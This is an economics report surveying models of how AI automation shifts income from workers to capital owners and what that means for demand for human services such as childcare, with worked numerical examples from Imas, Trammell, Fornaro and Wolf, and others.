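In *Robots Are Us*, Seth Benzell, Laurence Kotlikoff, Guillermo LaGarda and Jeffrey Sachs reach one of the bleakest results through saving. In Kotlikoff's description of the model, young people can write code or work as priests, the only job that code can't do. When code improves and lasts longer, firms want more of it. Coders' pay rises, some priests leave to write code, and the remaining priests earn more too, much as Baumol would expect.

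Eventually so much good code exists that firms need few new coders. More of the young become priests again, and wages fall. All saving in the model comes from young people's wages, while the old spend everything they have. Lower wages therefore leave the next generation with less capital, and total output can end up lower than if the code had never improved.

This last step depends on owners not saving much. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly on capital income save more than wage earners do. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, analyse when saving from machine and AI income becomes large enough to fund further automation. After that, automation no longer needs workers' savings, so falling wages need not stop it. Edhan and Hellman also find that total labour income can shrink near full automation while average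 pay in the surviving jobs holds steady or rises, because fewer jobs remain.

The size of the technological improvement also matters. Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015), in *Robots*, find that in some versions of their model small improvements in robots make people worse off, while large ones make them better off in the long run. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) makes a similar case from the history of computing. Computers do an enormous amount of work, but so cheaply that American business investment in computer equipment and software peaks at around 4 per cent of GDP. A machine only slightly cheaper than a worker replaces the worker without lowering the product's price much.

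Sachs and colleagues add that harm is more likely when saving is low and when consumers readily switch between goods that machines can make and those that need human workers. More saving by owners helps because it funds more machines, which can raise the value of human work.

### Two groups of customers

In an example invented for this report, machines make goods worth 100, and all of that income goes to the machines' owners. Every worker provides human services. Workers spend 30 per cent of their income on human services and the rest on goods. Owners also spend all their income on human services and goods, and goods include new machines.

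Let W be the total wage bill, G the value of the goods, a the share of income that workers spend on human services, and c the share that owners spend on them. All spending on human services becomes wages, so:

W = a × W + c × G

Subtracting a × W from both sides and dividing by 1 − a gives:

W = c × G ÷ (1 − a)

| Share owners spend on human services | Wage bill | Labour share | Goods workers can buy | Employment |
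|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30 ÷ 0.7 = 42.9 | 30% | 30 | Full |
| 5% | 5 ÷ 0.7 = 7.1 | 6.7% | 5 | Full |

Everyone has a job in both cases, but pay is six times as high in the first. Workers' spending on one another raises the wage bill from the 30 paid by owners to 42.9. But it can't replace the owners' spending, because workers also need goods and can get them only by selling services to owners.

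In both cases, owners buy 70 per cent of all hours of human services and workers buy the other 30 per cent. When owners want to spend less, the price of an hour falls until they buy as many hours as before, so the number of jobs and the hours worked do not change.

Growth can make up for owners spending a smaller share of their income on human services. If they spend only 5 per cent, the machines have to produce goods worth 600 instead of 100 to bring the wage bill back to 42.9. The labour share would still be 6.7 per cent, so wages can rise, as they do in Autor and Kausik, even when the labour share is very low. Growth doesn't help in Restrepo's limit, because total wages stop rising and the share of income spent on human work falls as fast as income grows.

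Workers could also leave human services. Suppose there are 100 of them, and each could make goods worth 0.2 by hand. In the first case, care pays 0.43 on average, so everyone stays. In the second case it would pay only 0.07, so people leave until care also pays 0.2. Total wages are then 20, of which workers spend 6 on human services, and owners spend another 5. That 11 pays for 55 care workers, and the other 45 make goods. Being able to make goods by hand nearly triples the lowest wage but eliminates almost half the jobs in care. Workers have this option only as long as they can get the land and materials they need.

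## Models in which lost wages reduce total spending

When wages adjust fully, displaced workers find other jobs at lower pay. In *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), a fictional memo dated June 2028, many stay unemployed and cut their spending instead. The investment-research firm Citrini Research wrote the memo with the investor Alap Shah, and the preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction".

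*Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises the scenario in the Citrini memo. In it, AI agents replace software engineers, financial advisers and middle managers, and firms spend the saved salaries on more AI, which lets them lay off more people. Former high earners default on their mortgages, unemployment reaches 10.2 per cent and the S&P 500 index of American shares falls by 38 per cent. Citrini uses the phrase "Ghost GDP" for output that enriches the owners of computing power but never reaches ordinary consumers. The memo helped set off a real fall in share prices, and Shah then called for a tax on gains from AI to cushion job losses, according to Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026).

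The trading firm Citadel Securities published a reply two days after the memo. According to Citadel Securities' *2026 global intelligence crisis* (2026), a lasting fall in demand would require all of the following:

- firms adopt AI much faster
- machines replace nearly all labour
- governments do not respond with taxes or spending
- investment absorbs almost none of the extra profit
- computing power grows without constraint

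Citadel also argues from national accounts that total output equals total purchases, so any rise in output must come with a rise in consumption, investment, government spending or net exports. This is a good objection to Ghost GDP, since somebody must be buying whatever the economy produces. But it doesn't rule out a slump, because firms can produce below capacity. If a factory could make 200 cars but makes only the 90 it can sell, it adds only 90 cars to GDP. The argument also doesn't show whether buyers will want childcare.

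Citadel's data show that in February 2026, job postings for software engineers were 11 per cent higher than a year before and daily use of AI at work was stable. This is evidence that mass layoffs had not begun, but it does not show how spending would respond if they did.

In a milder case, total spending keeps growing but services that sell to wage earners gain very little. This can happen when output per head rises while wages stagnate, as in Britain in the late 18th and early 19th centuries. Lichtenberg describes this period, which the economist Robert Allen named the "Engels' pause".

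### How output can halve

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas asks what conditions would produce a scenario like Citrini's. He begins with an imagined island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants at most 10 of each per day. Once machines do all the work, the workers earn nothing and buy nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 units, but the owners want only 200, so the machines sit mostly idle.

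In his formal model, firms produce only what people buy, and savings do not fund investment. Some consumption, the baseline, doesn't depend on income. The rest depends on the average MPC, weighted by how much of national income workers and owners receive. Every purchase becomes someone's income, part of which they spend again, so:

output = baseline consumption ÷ (1 − average MPC)

Workers spend 90 cents of an extra dollar and owners 20 cents.

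| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Average MPC | 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.62 | 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.235 |
| Baseline consumption | 38 | 40 |
| Output | 38 ÷ 0.38 = 100 | 40 ÷ 0.765 = 52 |
| Total wages | 60 | 2.6 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 50 |

Prices fall by 30 per cent, but baseline consumption rises only from 38 to 40 because people already have most of what they want. The economy shrinks to half its size, while owners end up about a quarter richer. Wages almost disappear, so a nursery that relies on parents' salaries would lose nearly all its customers unless the parents had savings or public support.

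*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) assumes that a dollar of capitalised AI profits adds about 1.6 cents to consumption. It uses this figure as an input for testing the model, not as an estimate of what AI will do. The figure applies to a dollar of wealth, such as a rise in the value of shares, while Imas's MPC of 0.20 for owners applies to a dollar of income. If the shares return 5.5 per cent a year, 1.6 cents is 29 per cent of the return, which is fairly close to Imas's 20 per cent.

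Imas doubts that AI will shrink the economy. His first reason is that the labour share would have to fall very far, while people are likely to keep jobs that need physical presence, trust or legal responsibility. His own numbers don't support this very well. With baseline consumption at 40, output falls below 100 once the labour share drops below about 57 per cent. How much people buy as prices fall matters more. If baseline consumption rose to about 76, output would stay at 100 even with a labour share of 5 per cent.

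His second reason, that people keep finding new things to want, is therefore more important. Past examples include air conditioning, foreign travel and video games, and AI could add life-extension treatments or virtual worlds. He also expects that governments would act before output fell that far, with more social insurance or a public fund that pays everyone a dividend from capital.

His remaining reason is that owners' savings could fund investment. Imas extends the example to an economy that invests 15 per cent of its output. Investment would then have to exceed 50 per cent of output to keep output at 100 after the labour share falls. If investment stays at 15 per cent, the economy shrinks further than before, to about 37.

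Fifty per cent is far more than Citadel's figure for AI investment in 2026, which is $650 billion, or 2 per cent of American GDP. But an economy in which machines could do nearly all work would also offer far more to invest in. In an interview with Imas and Trammell, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said it was crazy to think people would have AGI and not want to build more data centres to run it. Imas agreed that the economy would shrink only if owners reached a hard limit on what they wanted to buy and their savings never became investment, both of which he considered improbable. He contrasted this with the Great Depression, when technology was not increasing the economy's productive capacity as much.

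This reply is convincing about total spending but much less reassuring about demand for human services. Patel pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg could have Meta pay out its profits and spend his share, but prefers to let his wealth grow while Meta builds data centres. Once robots do the building, that investment need not generate wages that people could spend on services such as nurseries. Trammell added that people who never lose the desire to accumulate capital will save the most and eventually own most of the wealth. Imas replied that if people have enough of what capital produces, the return on investment falls and the rich consume more. He has since argued that much of this consumption would go to relational work.

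### What central banks can do

Extra saving normally pushes interest rates down, which encourages firms to borrow and invest. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, study how far a central bank can rely on this effect. They combine Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model with wages that adjust slowly. In their model, workers spend everything they earn. The richest tenth of households own all the capital and value wealth for its own sake, so they save a larger share of each extra dollar as they get richer.

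Suppose first that the central bank holds the real interest rate, the rate after inflation, constant. Workers' wages buy a fraction of output equal to the labour share. Owners' consumption and investment have to buy the rest, and at a constant interest rate both depend on total capital income. Only one level of capital income then makes purchases equal output, so:

capital share × output = a constant

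In their simulation, automation raises the capital share from 40 to 43 per cent. Output must then fall to 93 per cent of its old level (40 ÷ 43), although the economy could eventually produce 10 per cent more than before. Total wages fall from 60 to 53 per cent of the original output. This fall comes almost entirely from lost jobs, since the parameters imply about 13 per cent less employment and slightly higher real pay for those still working.

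Fornaro and Wolf chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, not as a forecast. Still, their example weighs against Citadel's list of conditions because it produces a slump without machines replacing nearly everyone. A shift of three percentage points from labour to capital is enough if the central bank doesn't respond.

If the central bank instead cuts rates whenever necessary to keep everyone employed, the same automation causes a boom. Output eventually reaches 110, and workers receive 57 per cent of it, or about 63, compared with 60 at the start. But workers' consumption falls at first, because the labour share drops before firms have built most of the machines that make the economy richer. The early growth is in investment. A nursery could therefore have several bad years during an AI boom, even if monetary policy works as intended.

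Fornaro and Wolf see two limits to what monetary policy can do. The first is that keeping everyone employed may cause inflation early on. Firms that can automate more tasks want fewer workers at the old wage, so real wages have to fall for everyone to keep a job. Employers rarely cut pay in money terms, so prices have to rise faster than pay. A central bank that refuses to allow this inflation has to accept unemployment.

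Once the investment boom ends, consumption is weak, and keeping everyone employed takes a lower interest rate than before. If the central bank cannot cut that far, output stays below what the economy could produce. In the simulation, the central bank has very little room to cut, because the real rate on bonds starts at about 0.5 per cent and cannot fall below zero. The floor usually applies to the rate before subtracting inflation, so with inflation at 2 per cent, a central bank could push the real rate to about −2 per cent. A shortfall in output is still possible, but probably less close than the simulation suggests.

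They therefore propose employment subsidies or cuts in taxes on labour. If the government pays a fraction *s* of firms' wage bills, funded by a tax on owners, workers' share of income becomes:

workers' share = (1 − capital share) ÷ (1 − s)

When capital's share of income is 43 per cent, a 5 per cent subsidy brings workers' share back to 60 per cent. Lower labour costs restrain prices and higher incomes support spending, so the subsidy helps with both of monetary policy's problems. But if the economy is already at full employment, workers' extra consumption leads the central bank to raise interest rates, and investment falls.

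The model has only one consumer good, so it doesn't distinguish care from other things people buy. But a general wage subsidy should help human services more than it helps most other businesses. A nursery, for example, spends most of its money on wages, and its customers are mainly people who would receive the extra income.

### Why firms may automate more than is good for them

Fornaro and Wolf trace the slump to firms that each ignore the effect of their layoffs on other firms' sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) build a model around this behaviour in *The AI Layoff Trap* and ask why firms that can see the danger still lay off workers.

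A number of identical firms, N, sell to the same customers, who include their own workers. A worker costs w and AI costs c for the same task, so automating it saves s = w − c. A laid-off worker recovers a fraction η of the lost pay from a new job or public support, and workers spend a fraction λ of their income on what this sector sells. Each automated task therefore costs the sector, in lost sales:

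ℓ = λ × (1 − η) × w

The firm that automates loses only ℓ ÷ N, because all the firms share the fall in sales equally. Automation also gets harder as it proceeds. When a firm has automated a fraction α of its tasks, the next one costs an extra kα to set up. The firm stops when its own gain reaches zero, while firms acting together would count all of the lost sales:

each firm alone: α = (s − ℓ ÷ N) ÷ k

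all firms together: α = (s − ℓ) ÷ k

In the main numerical case, AI costs 30 per cent of the wage, workers spend half their income in the sector, and laid-off workers recover 30 per cent of their pay. With the wage set at 1, s is 0.70 and ℓ is 0.35. With very many firms, each automates twice as much as would maximise their joint profit. With seven firms and k equal to 1, each automates 65 per cent of its tasks, while 35 per cent would maximise joint profit.

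All seven firms still earn more than if none had automated, but the gain is only 1.6 per cent of their original wage bill instead of 6.1 per cent. A firm can't do better by stopping at 35 per cent, because the other six would go on reducing its sales. Firms do worst when AI is only a little cheaper than people. If automation costs nothing to set up, they can end up with less profit than they started with, but only when ℓ is greater than s, which in this example means AI costs more than 65 per cent of the wage.

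Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas then compare six policies. The table applies their formulas to the case with seven firms.

| Policy | Tasks each firm automates | Best for the firms jointly | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% | Each firm bears a seventh of the lost sales |
| Retraining that halves workers' lost pay | 67.5% | 52.5% | Layoffs destroy less spending, so the gap narrows |
| Universal basic income | 65% | 35% | Sales rise by the same amount whatever a firm does |
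| Tax on profits | 65% | 35% | It takes the same fraction of profit at every level of automation |
| Giving workers all the profits | 61% | 35% | Workers spend only half of the money in the sector |
| An agreement among four firms | 50% for the four, 65% for the rest | 35% | Members ignore losses to non-members, and each gains by cheating |
| Automation tax of 30% of the wage | 35% | 35% | Each firm pays for the sales it costs the other six |

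Only the automation tax closes the gap completely. The paper suggests spending the revenue on retraining, which would reduce lost pay and allow a lower tax later.

The ranking is based on firms' incentive to automate, so someone who cares about human services might rank the policies differently. In this model, a basic income doesn't prevent any layoffs, but it gives laid-off parents money for nursery fees. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas regard it as a complement to the tax because it raises living standards. Retraining may work less well than the table suggests, because the model assumes that the new jobs exist. If many displaced clerks retrain as carers while fewer families can pay for care, the clerks could recover only a small fraction of their former pay.

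Their baseline holds wages fixed. If layoffs push wages down, people become cheaper relative to machines, and firms automate less. If the wage in the example fell from 1 to 0.6, each firm would automate 27 per cent of its tasks instead of 65 per cent. They prove that firms still automate more than is jointly best, because each still bears only its own share of the lost sales. More people would keep their jobs, but on 40 per cent less pay, so the nursery would not be much better off.

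The baseline also assumes that owners spend nothing in the sector. If they spent half their profits there, the seven firms would still automate 61 per cent of their tasks, but automation would reduce the sector's sales by less. If there were also no set-up costs, the owners' spending would exactly replace the workers' lost spending. The model also leaves out what AI suppliers and installers do with the money they receive.

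Another assumption, at least as important, is that every firm produces the same amount however much it automates. When spending falls, prices therefore fall too, and customers get the same goods for less. The model's losses are in money income, so they overstate the harm to anyone who still has an income. They are more worrying for a nursery, which can't cut its fees much without cutting pay or staff.

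The other assumption is that workers spend half their income on their own sector's products, which is not true of insurance clerks. If clerks spend 5 per cent, the gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to three. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that looking at one sector understates the problem, because layoffs reduce sales in every other sector too. They are right about the total loss, but because most of the lost sales fall on other businesses, such as nurseries, insurers have almost no reason of their own to limit layoffs. Some of the money insurers save also becomes spending elsewhere.

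### When layoffs in one industry cost another its customers

Guerrieri, Lorenzoni, Straub and Werning (2022), in *Macroeconomic Implications of COVID-19*, worked out when a loss in one sector reduces demand in another. In their model, a pandemic closes one sector, such as restaurants, while the other stays open. If all households share the lost income, perhaps through insurance, spending in the open sector falls short of what it can produce only when people would rather postpone spending than switch to other goods, meaning that the elasticity of substitution over time exceeds that between the sectors. If laid-off workers have no insurance and cannot borrow, they cut back on everything, so a shortage of demand arises more easily.

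AI differs from a pandemic because the automated product stays on sale and usually gets cheaper. Customers don't have to find something else to buy, and they have money left over. What carries over from the pandemic model is the loss of income among people who have no way to replace it. Demand for childcare falls if:

cuts by laid-off workers > extra childcare bought by owners and by customers who pay lower prices

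Suppose an insurer lays off clerks, saving $100 in salaries, and divides the saving equally between lower premiums and higher profits. The clerks had spent $10 of that $100 on childcare. If policyholders spend 6 per cent of their share on childcare and shareholders spend 1 per cent of theirs, childcare spending falls from $10 to $3.50. Total spending needn't fall, because the rest of the money may all go to other purchases.

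The same calculation can favour other human services. Retired policyholders, for example, may spend what they save on home help.

### When the money leaves town

An insurer's shareholders may live far from the nurseries its employees use. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) models a region where service firms, such as law and accounting offices, choose between keeping a full team that works with AI and letting AI replace much of the team. A full team delivers better work and leaves the firm with more of each dollar of sales, but the firm has to pay salaries even when business is slow. Automated firms pay an outside AI supplier for each job.

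Whether a firm automates depends on the size of the local market, which depends on what other firms choose. Suppose a full team costs 100 and automation would replace 60 per cent of it. After AI fees, a firm keeps 90 cents of each dollar of sales with a full team and 50 cents if it automates. Clients outside the region spend 120 with each firm, workers spend half their wages on local services, and the owners live elsewhere. The local market is then 170 per firm if every firm keeps its team and 140 if every firm automates.

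| What the other firms do | Profit with a full team | Profit if automated |
|---|---|---|
| Keep their teams | 0.9 × 170 − 100 = 53 | 0.5 × 170 − 40 = 45 |
| Automate | 0.9 × 140 − 100 = 26 | 0.5 × 140 − 40 = 30 |

Each firm does best by copying the others, so all firms keeping their teams and all firms automating are both stable outcomes. All firms earn more when everyone keeps a team, but a firm that rebuilt its team alone would lose money. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, by contrast, a firm automates regardless of what the others do. Banerjee and Wang propose that automated firms make payments to firms that keep their teams. Because keeping teams is stable once all firms do it, these payments could stop when the teams were back. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas instead need a tax for as long as laid-off workers have not recovered their lost pay.

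Firms reorganise at different times, so a firm that expects others to automate may do so itself before local sales have fallen. Better AI can then lead firms across a region to automate even though all of them would still make more profit by keeping their teams.

Flexible wages make the trap less likely because firms can rebuild a team more easily when staff are cheaper. If owners live locally, profits stay in the region, but automated firms still send half of each dollar of sales to the AI supplier. Banerjee and Wang show that local ownership can widen the range of cases in which both outcomes are stable. In the example, the range is from 57 to 68 per cent of the team replaced if owners live elsewhere, and from 64 to 87 per cent if they live locally and spend like their neighbours. Because the range also starts higher with local owners, firms that could replace 60 per cent of their staff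 would escape the trap.

The region's human services lose more than its law firms do. When every firm automates, each firm's market shrinks by only 18 per cent because outside clients keep buying. A nursery serves only residents, whose spending on local services falls from 50 to 20. If childcare keeps its usual share of that spending, the nursery loses 60 per cent of its income. Total spending in the country may not fall, since the AI supplier and the absent owners receive the money and can spend it where they live.

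A hospital funded by the national government can help the region recover, because its staff spend part of their pay in town. In the example, public wages of 40 per local firm would add 20 to each firm's market. A firm would then earn 44 with a full team and 40 without one, even if every other firm had automated, so firms would start rebuilding their teams.

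## Household spending: do people buy more human services as they get richer?

When AI moves income from office workers to the owners of machines, demand for human services depends on what each group buys. Richer Americans spend a larger share of their budgets on most human services. This is encouraging for care workers if people also devote a larger share to these services as they grow richer, and if enough people do grow richer.

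### Spending by income group

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures* (2026) divides American households into fifths by income before tax. In 2025 the top fifth, with incomes above about $160,600, spent an average of $159,512, 4.2 times as much as the bottom fifth.

The gap is wider for education. The top fifth of households spent an average of $4,492 on it in 2024, compared with $1,569 for all households, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Expenditures* (2025). The top fifth therefore accounted for about 57 per cent of household spending on education.

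The survey also has a personal services category, mainly childcare and care for elderly or disabled people. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Expenditures* (2025) and the bureau's matching series provide 2014 to 2016 averages for comparing households near the middle of the income range with those in the ninth tenth, just below the richest tenth. The totals for both groups come from the bureau's spending series.

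| Average per year, 2014–2016 | Fifth tenth | Ninth tenth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All spending | $42,643 | $86,068 | 2.0 |
| Personal services | $185 | $870 | 4.7 |
| Personal services as a share of spending | 0.4% | 1.0% | 2.3 |

The same figures suggest that care spending is vulnerable when incomes fall. If a household in the ninth tenth lost enough income to spend like one in the middle, its total spending would halve, but its spending on care would fall by 79 per cent.

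However, many households near the top have high incomes because two adults have jobs, and working parents need childcare. These figures therefore can't show how much childcare a family would buy if its income came from shares and nobody went out to work.

Income in a single year can also be a misleading measure of how rich a household is. The poorest tenth of households spent $1,162 on education in 2014, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, while households just above the middle spent $678. This is probably because the poorest tenth includes many students, whose incomes are low for a few years while they or their parents pay for college.

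### How much labour goes into a household's budget

Hubmer (2023), in *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, asked whether richer households buy products that take more labour to produce. He combined the spending survey with detailed accounts of what American industries buy from one another. An earlier version, Hubmer (2018), uses 91,894 households surveyed between 1980 and 2015. All were headed by someone aged 25 to 65, which leaves out most students and pensioners.

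His measure of labour covers the whole supply chain:

labour share of a product = v × producer's own labour share + (1 − v) × labour share of its inputs

Here v is the part of the price that the producer adds, and the rest pays suppliers. Suppose a restaurant adds 60 cents of each dollar spent on a meal, 80 per cent of that goes to its staff, and its suppliers' products have a labour share of 55 per cent. The meal's labour share is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.55, or 70 per cent. Hubmer averaged these shares over everything each household bought. The average was 6 to 8 percentage points higher for households at the 90th percentile of income than for those at the 10th.

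The category figures below come from Hubmer's *Supplement to "The Race Between Preferences and Technology"* (2023) and are averages for 1982 to 2012. The elasticities are again relative to total spending, not income.

| Category | Share of budget, richest quarter ÷ poorest quarter | Elasticity | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arts, entertainment and recreation | 2.7 | 1.97 | 66% |
| Education | 2.4 | 1.43 | 79% |
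| Hotels and restaurants | 1.6 | 1.68 | 71% |
| Other services, such as hairdressing and repairs | 1.5 | 1.56 | 74% |
| Health and social care, including childcare | 1.2 | 1.35 | 75% |
| Housing | 0.8 | 0.46 | 17% |
| Food, clothing and similar manufactures | 0.6 | 0.44 | 56% |

All five groups of human services are luxuries in the economist's sense, with elasticities above one. Housing has an elasticity below one, which is why broad categories can mislead. When Hubmer sorts spending into only manufactures and services, the link between labour content and elasticity almost disappears. Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri's broad services category has the same weakness.

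The health elasticity of 1.35 deserves the least weight, because the survey records only what patients pay themselves. Health and social care therefore make up 3 per cent of spending in the survey but 17 per cent of consumption in the national accounts. The elasticity is a poor guide to demand for hospital nurses, since insurers and governments pay most of their wages.

Part of the pattern may also reflect taste, since graduates might pay for their children's tuition at any income. When Hubmer compares households with similar education and occupations, the overall link between labour content and elasticity weakens by only about a fifth.

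A more basic limit is that labour content measures how many people production currently needs, and customers may not care whether people do the work. Warehousing and couriers have a labour share of 77 per cent, higher than that of restaurants, yet few customers would mind if a machine packed their order.

Hubmer's larger result concerns the American labour share since 1950. In the 2018 version, his model attributes the change to three forces, in percentage points:

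| | 1950–1982 | 1982–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms replace labour with cheaper equipment | −3.6 | −8.0 |
| Richer customers buy more labour-intensive products | +4.2 | +3.5 |
| Customers switch to products that have become cheaper | −0.1 | −1.0 |
| Total in the model | +0.4 | −5.5 |

Rising incomes pushed spending towards labour throughout the period. This shift offset automation until about 1982, but was no longer enough after that because equipment became cheaper so quickly.

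*Income-Driven Labor Market Polarization* (Comin, Mestieri and Danieli) estimates that the income effect also accounts for 64 per cent of the rise in low-skill occupations' share of American employment between 1980 and 2016, and 90 per cent of the rise in their share of wages.

### Imas's case for relational work

In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects AI to strengthen this shift in spending. As machines make commodities cheaper, people can buy the same things and have money left over. If they want more human contact as they get richer, they spend that money in the relational sector, which creates jobs there. The Baumol effect then raises the sector's share of spending further.

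He offers Starbucks as an early sign. Making coffee is easy to automate, and the company tried running its shops with fewer workers and more machines. It decided this was a mistake and is now hiring more baristas per shop.

Imas also thinks this demand won't run out, because people want some things more when others can't have them. His experiments suggest that products feel less exclusive when AI helps make them. Owning more doesn't by itself satisfy a wish to have what others lack, so he thinks relational spending makes a collapse in demand less likely.

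He argues that jobs will move into relational work and that this sector will remain a substantial part of the economy. He doesn't argue that labour's share of national income must rise, or even hold steady. His argument is about rich countries, and he considers the outlook more worrying for developing countries that rely on making commodities for them.

Cheaper goods leave households more to spend on human services only if they keep most of their income. Suppose a family earns $80,000 and spends half on goods and half on services such as tutoring, restaurants and childcare. If AI makes the goods 80 per cent cheaper, the same goods cost $8,000 instead of $40,000, which frees $32,000 for services. But if the family's income also falls by more than 40 per cent, it has less to spend on services than before.

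### When plentiful machines favour human work

The economist Philip Trammell doubts that even customers who do grow richer will keep the labour share high. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he starts with the strongest case against his own view. Let K be the machine-made goods each person consumes and L the human services. A person's satisfaction, which economists call utility, is:

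u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Goods can provide up to 10 units of utility and human services at most 1. People with these tastes could live well without any human services. But one more unit of goods adds 10e^(−K), which shrinks quickly as goods become plentiful, while one more unit of human services adds e^(−L). Prices have to be proportional to these amounts, since otherwise people would buy less of one and more of the other. Labour's share of spending is therefore:

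labour share = L × e^(−L) ÷ (L × e^(−L) + K × 10e^(−K))

The supply of human time is limited, so hold L at 1 while machines produce more and more.

| Goods per person (K) | Labour share | Price of a unit of human services, in goods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.1 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.3 |
| 5 | 52% | 5.5 |
| 10 | 99% | 810 |

People could end up with so many goods that they would value a little more human attention above another doubling of those goods. Most growth models exclude this outcome because they combine everything people buy into a single good called output.

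Human services are also a luxury in this example. When K is 5 and the average budget is 1, a person with a budget below 0.38 buys none, while an extremely rich person spends about five-sixths of their budget on human services. A survey of this imaginary economy would look much like Hubmer's.

### Other scarce goods and the customer's time

Human services keep their value in Trammell's example because they are the only thing that stays scarce. In reality they would compete with other scarce goods, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts, minerals, private flight paths and anything under patent. Trammell points out that arts, entertainment and recreation make up only 1.1 per cent of American GDP, and wages in that sector less than 0.6 per cent. Mining makes up 1.2 per cent. If a small sector could grow to dominate the economy because its product is scarce, mining would be as plausible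 a candidate as the performing arts.

Some machine-made products also stay valuable no matter how many are made, because buyers want more than their rivals have. If an army or a company's cybersecurity team doubles its computing power, its rivals want to do the same. Other people may never stop wanting more capital, such as philanthropists who can always find another use for it, or billionaires who compete over the size of their fortunes. Imas's point about exclusivity weakens his argument here, since the very rich can seek status by owning a rocket company as well as by employing a large staff.

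Trammell's argument about time bears more directly on human services. Let L now be the fraction of a person's time spent with a human performer, carer or guide, and let N measure the quality of what machines offer:

u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^(−K)) + L

Once N(1 − e^(−K)) is greater than 1, an hour with a machine-made experience is worth more than an hour with a person. People would then turn down the human service even if it were free, because it would take time from something they enjoy more. Trammell expects this to happen with taxis. Passengers who prefer a driverless car wouldn't take a ride with a human driver at any price.

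The argument is strong for concerts, restaurant meals and guided walks, which use up the customer's own time. It is much weaker for childcare and home help, which give customers time back. Better ways to spend an evening make a babysitter more valuable, as long as no machine can look after the children equally well. But they may also reduce demand for childcare by leading people to have fewer children. Trammell cites an argument by Yanagimoto that people are having fewer children partly because other uses of their time keep improving.

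### New products

Trammell's most important objection is that his own example assumes a fixed range of goods. Coca-Cola had an advantage in the American soft-drink market similar to that of human labour, since only the company could make the original and it could limit supply to keep the price up. Americans now drink several times as much soda per head as they did a century ago. If all the extra soda had been 7Up, people would have tired of it and Coke's share of spending would have risen. Instead, rivals invented hundreds of other drinks, and the original Coke's share of soda sales fell from over 50 per cent in 1940 to under 20 per cent today.

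He makes the same point with Mongolia in the year 1000. An economist there could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend nearly everything on singers. After a thousand years of growth, singers still receive a tiny share of spending, because inventors came up with new things to buy, such as cars and smartphones.

In the utility function, new products raise the ceiling of 10. Suppose the ceiling rises in proportion to the quantity of goods, so that ten times as many goods come with ten times as much for people to want:

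u = 10m(1 − e^(−K/m)) + (1 − e^(−L)), with m rising in step with K

When K reaches 10, labour's share of spending is 1 per cent instead of 99 per cent. The outcome now depends on how fast inventors find new uses for machines compared with how fast machines multiply.

Wages needn't fall, though. In this version, a unit of human services still buys 0.1 units of goods when K is 10, as it did when K was 1, and those goods now include better kinds. Trammell's essay is about labour's share of income, and he thinks real wages may well rise.

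### What the evidence can settle

Surveys comparing rich and poor households can't settle the disagreement between Imas and Trammell, because everyone surveyed chooses from the same range of products. In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell asks how well a study of people with 40 times the average income in medieval England would have predicted the budget of an American on $40,000 in 2026. The medieval rich spent heavily on servants and craftsmen, but they couldn't buy the cars and appliances that their descendants would buy instead, because those products didn't exist yet.

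Hubmer's decomposition has the advantage of covering decades in which new products kept arriving. There was an income effect, but technology outweighed it after 1982. Imas and Trammell both accept this result, but Imas takes it as evidence that relational work can grow while the total labour share falls, and Trammell takes it as evidence that technology can outweigh people's taste for labour-intensive products.

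Hubmer suggested in 2018 that new products might take more labour to make than old ones, and that rich households buy them first, which would explain his survey results. *Automation, New Technology and Non-Homothetic Preferences* (Struck and Velic, 2019) models a similar process, in which demand keeps moving to more sophisticated goods and labour keeps a substantial share of income despite centuries of automation. This depends on new products needing people at first, which they would not if AI could design them and run the factory from the first day.

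Jaravel (2017) also found that growing demand for a type of product leads firms to introduce more varieties of it, so variety has increased faster for high-income households. If most of the gains from AI go to owners, firms will invent things for them. Some of those could be new kinds of human service, but firms that own machines have more to gain from inventing new uses for machines.

Imas and Trammell also disagree about what counts as relational work. Trammell's evidence concerns singers and other performers. Imas replies that the relevant sector includes care, education, hospitality and therapy, and already employs nearly 50 million Americans. He is right that performers are too narrow a test. But the size of the broader sector is not a good measure of people's preference for human service either, because until now customers have had no machine that could teach a class or bathe a patient.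 In his interview with Patel, Imas says nobody has the necessary data on how much customers would pay to keep a person in each job when a machine could do all of it. He also accepts that if machine-made products multiply fast enough and human services don't, the labour share goes to zero.

### How few customers could be enough

The top fifth of American households accounted for 39 per cent of the spending and 52 per cent of the income recorded by the Bureau of Labor Statistics in 2025. The bottom two-fifths accounted for 22 per cent of the spending.

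The top fifth's share of spending, 39 per cent, could be too high or too low. The survey counts insurance and pension contributions as spending. These average 12 per cent of the total and are probably a larger share for high earners, so the top fifth's share of actual consumption may be lower. But Hubmer notes that the survey has become less representative of the consumption in the national accounts. If the missing spending is mostly by the rich, their share is higher. For example, if the top fifth spends 50 per cent more than the survey records, and the figures for everyone else are accurate, its share is 49 per cent. Any estimate also depends on whether it includes health care that insurers and governments buy for patients.

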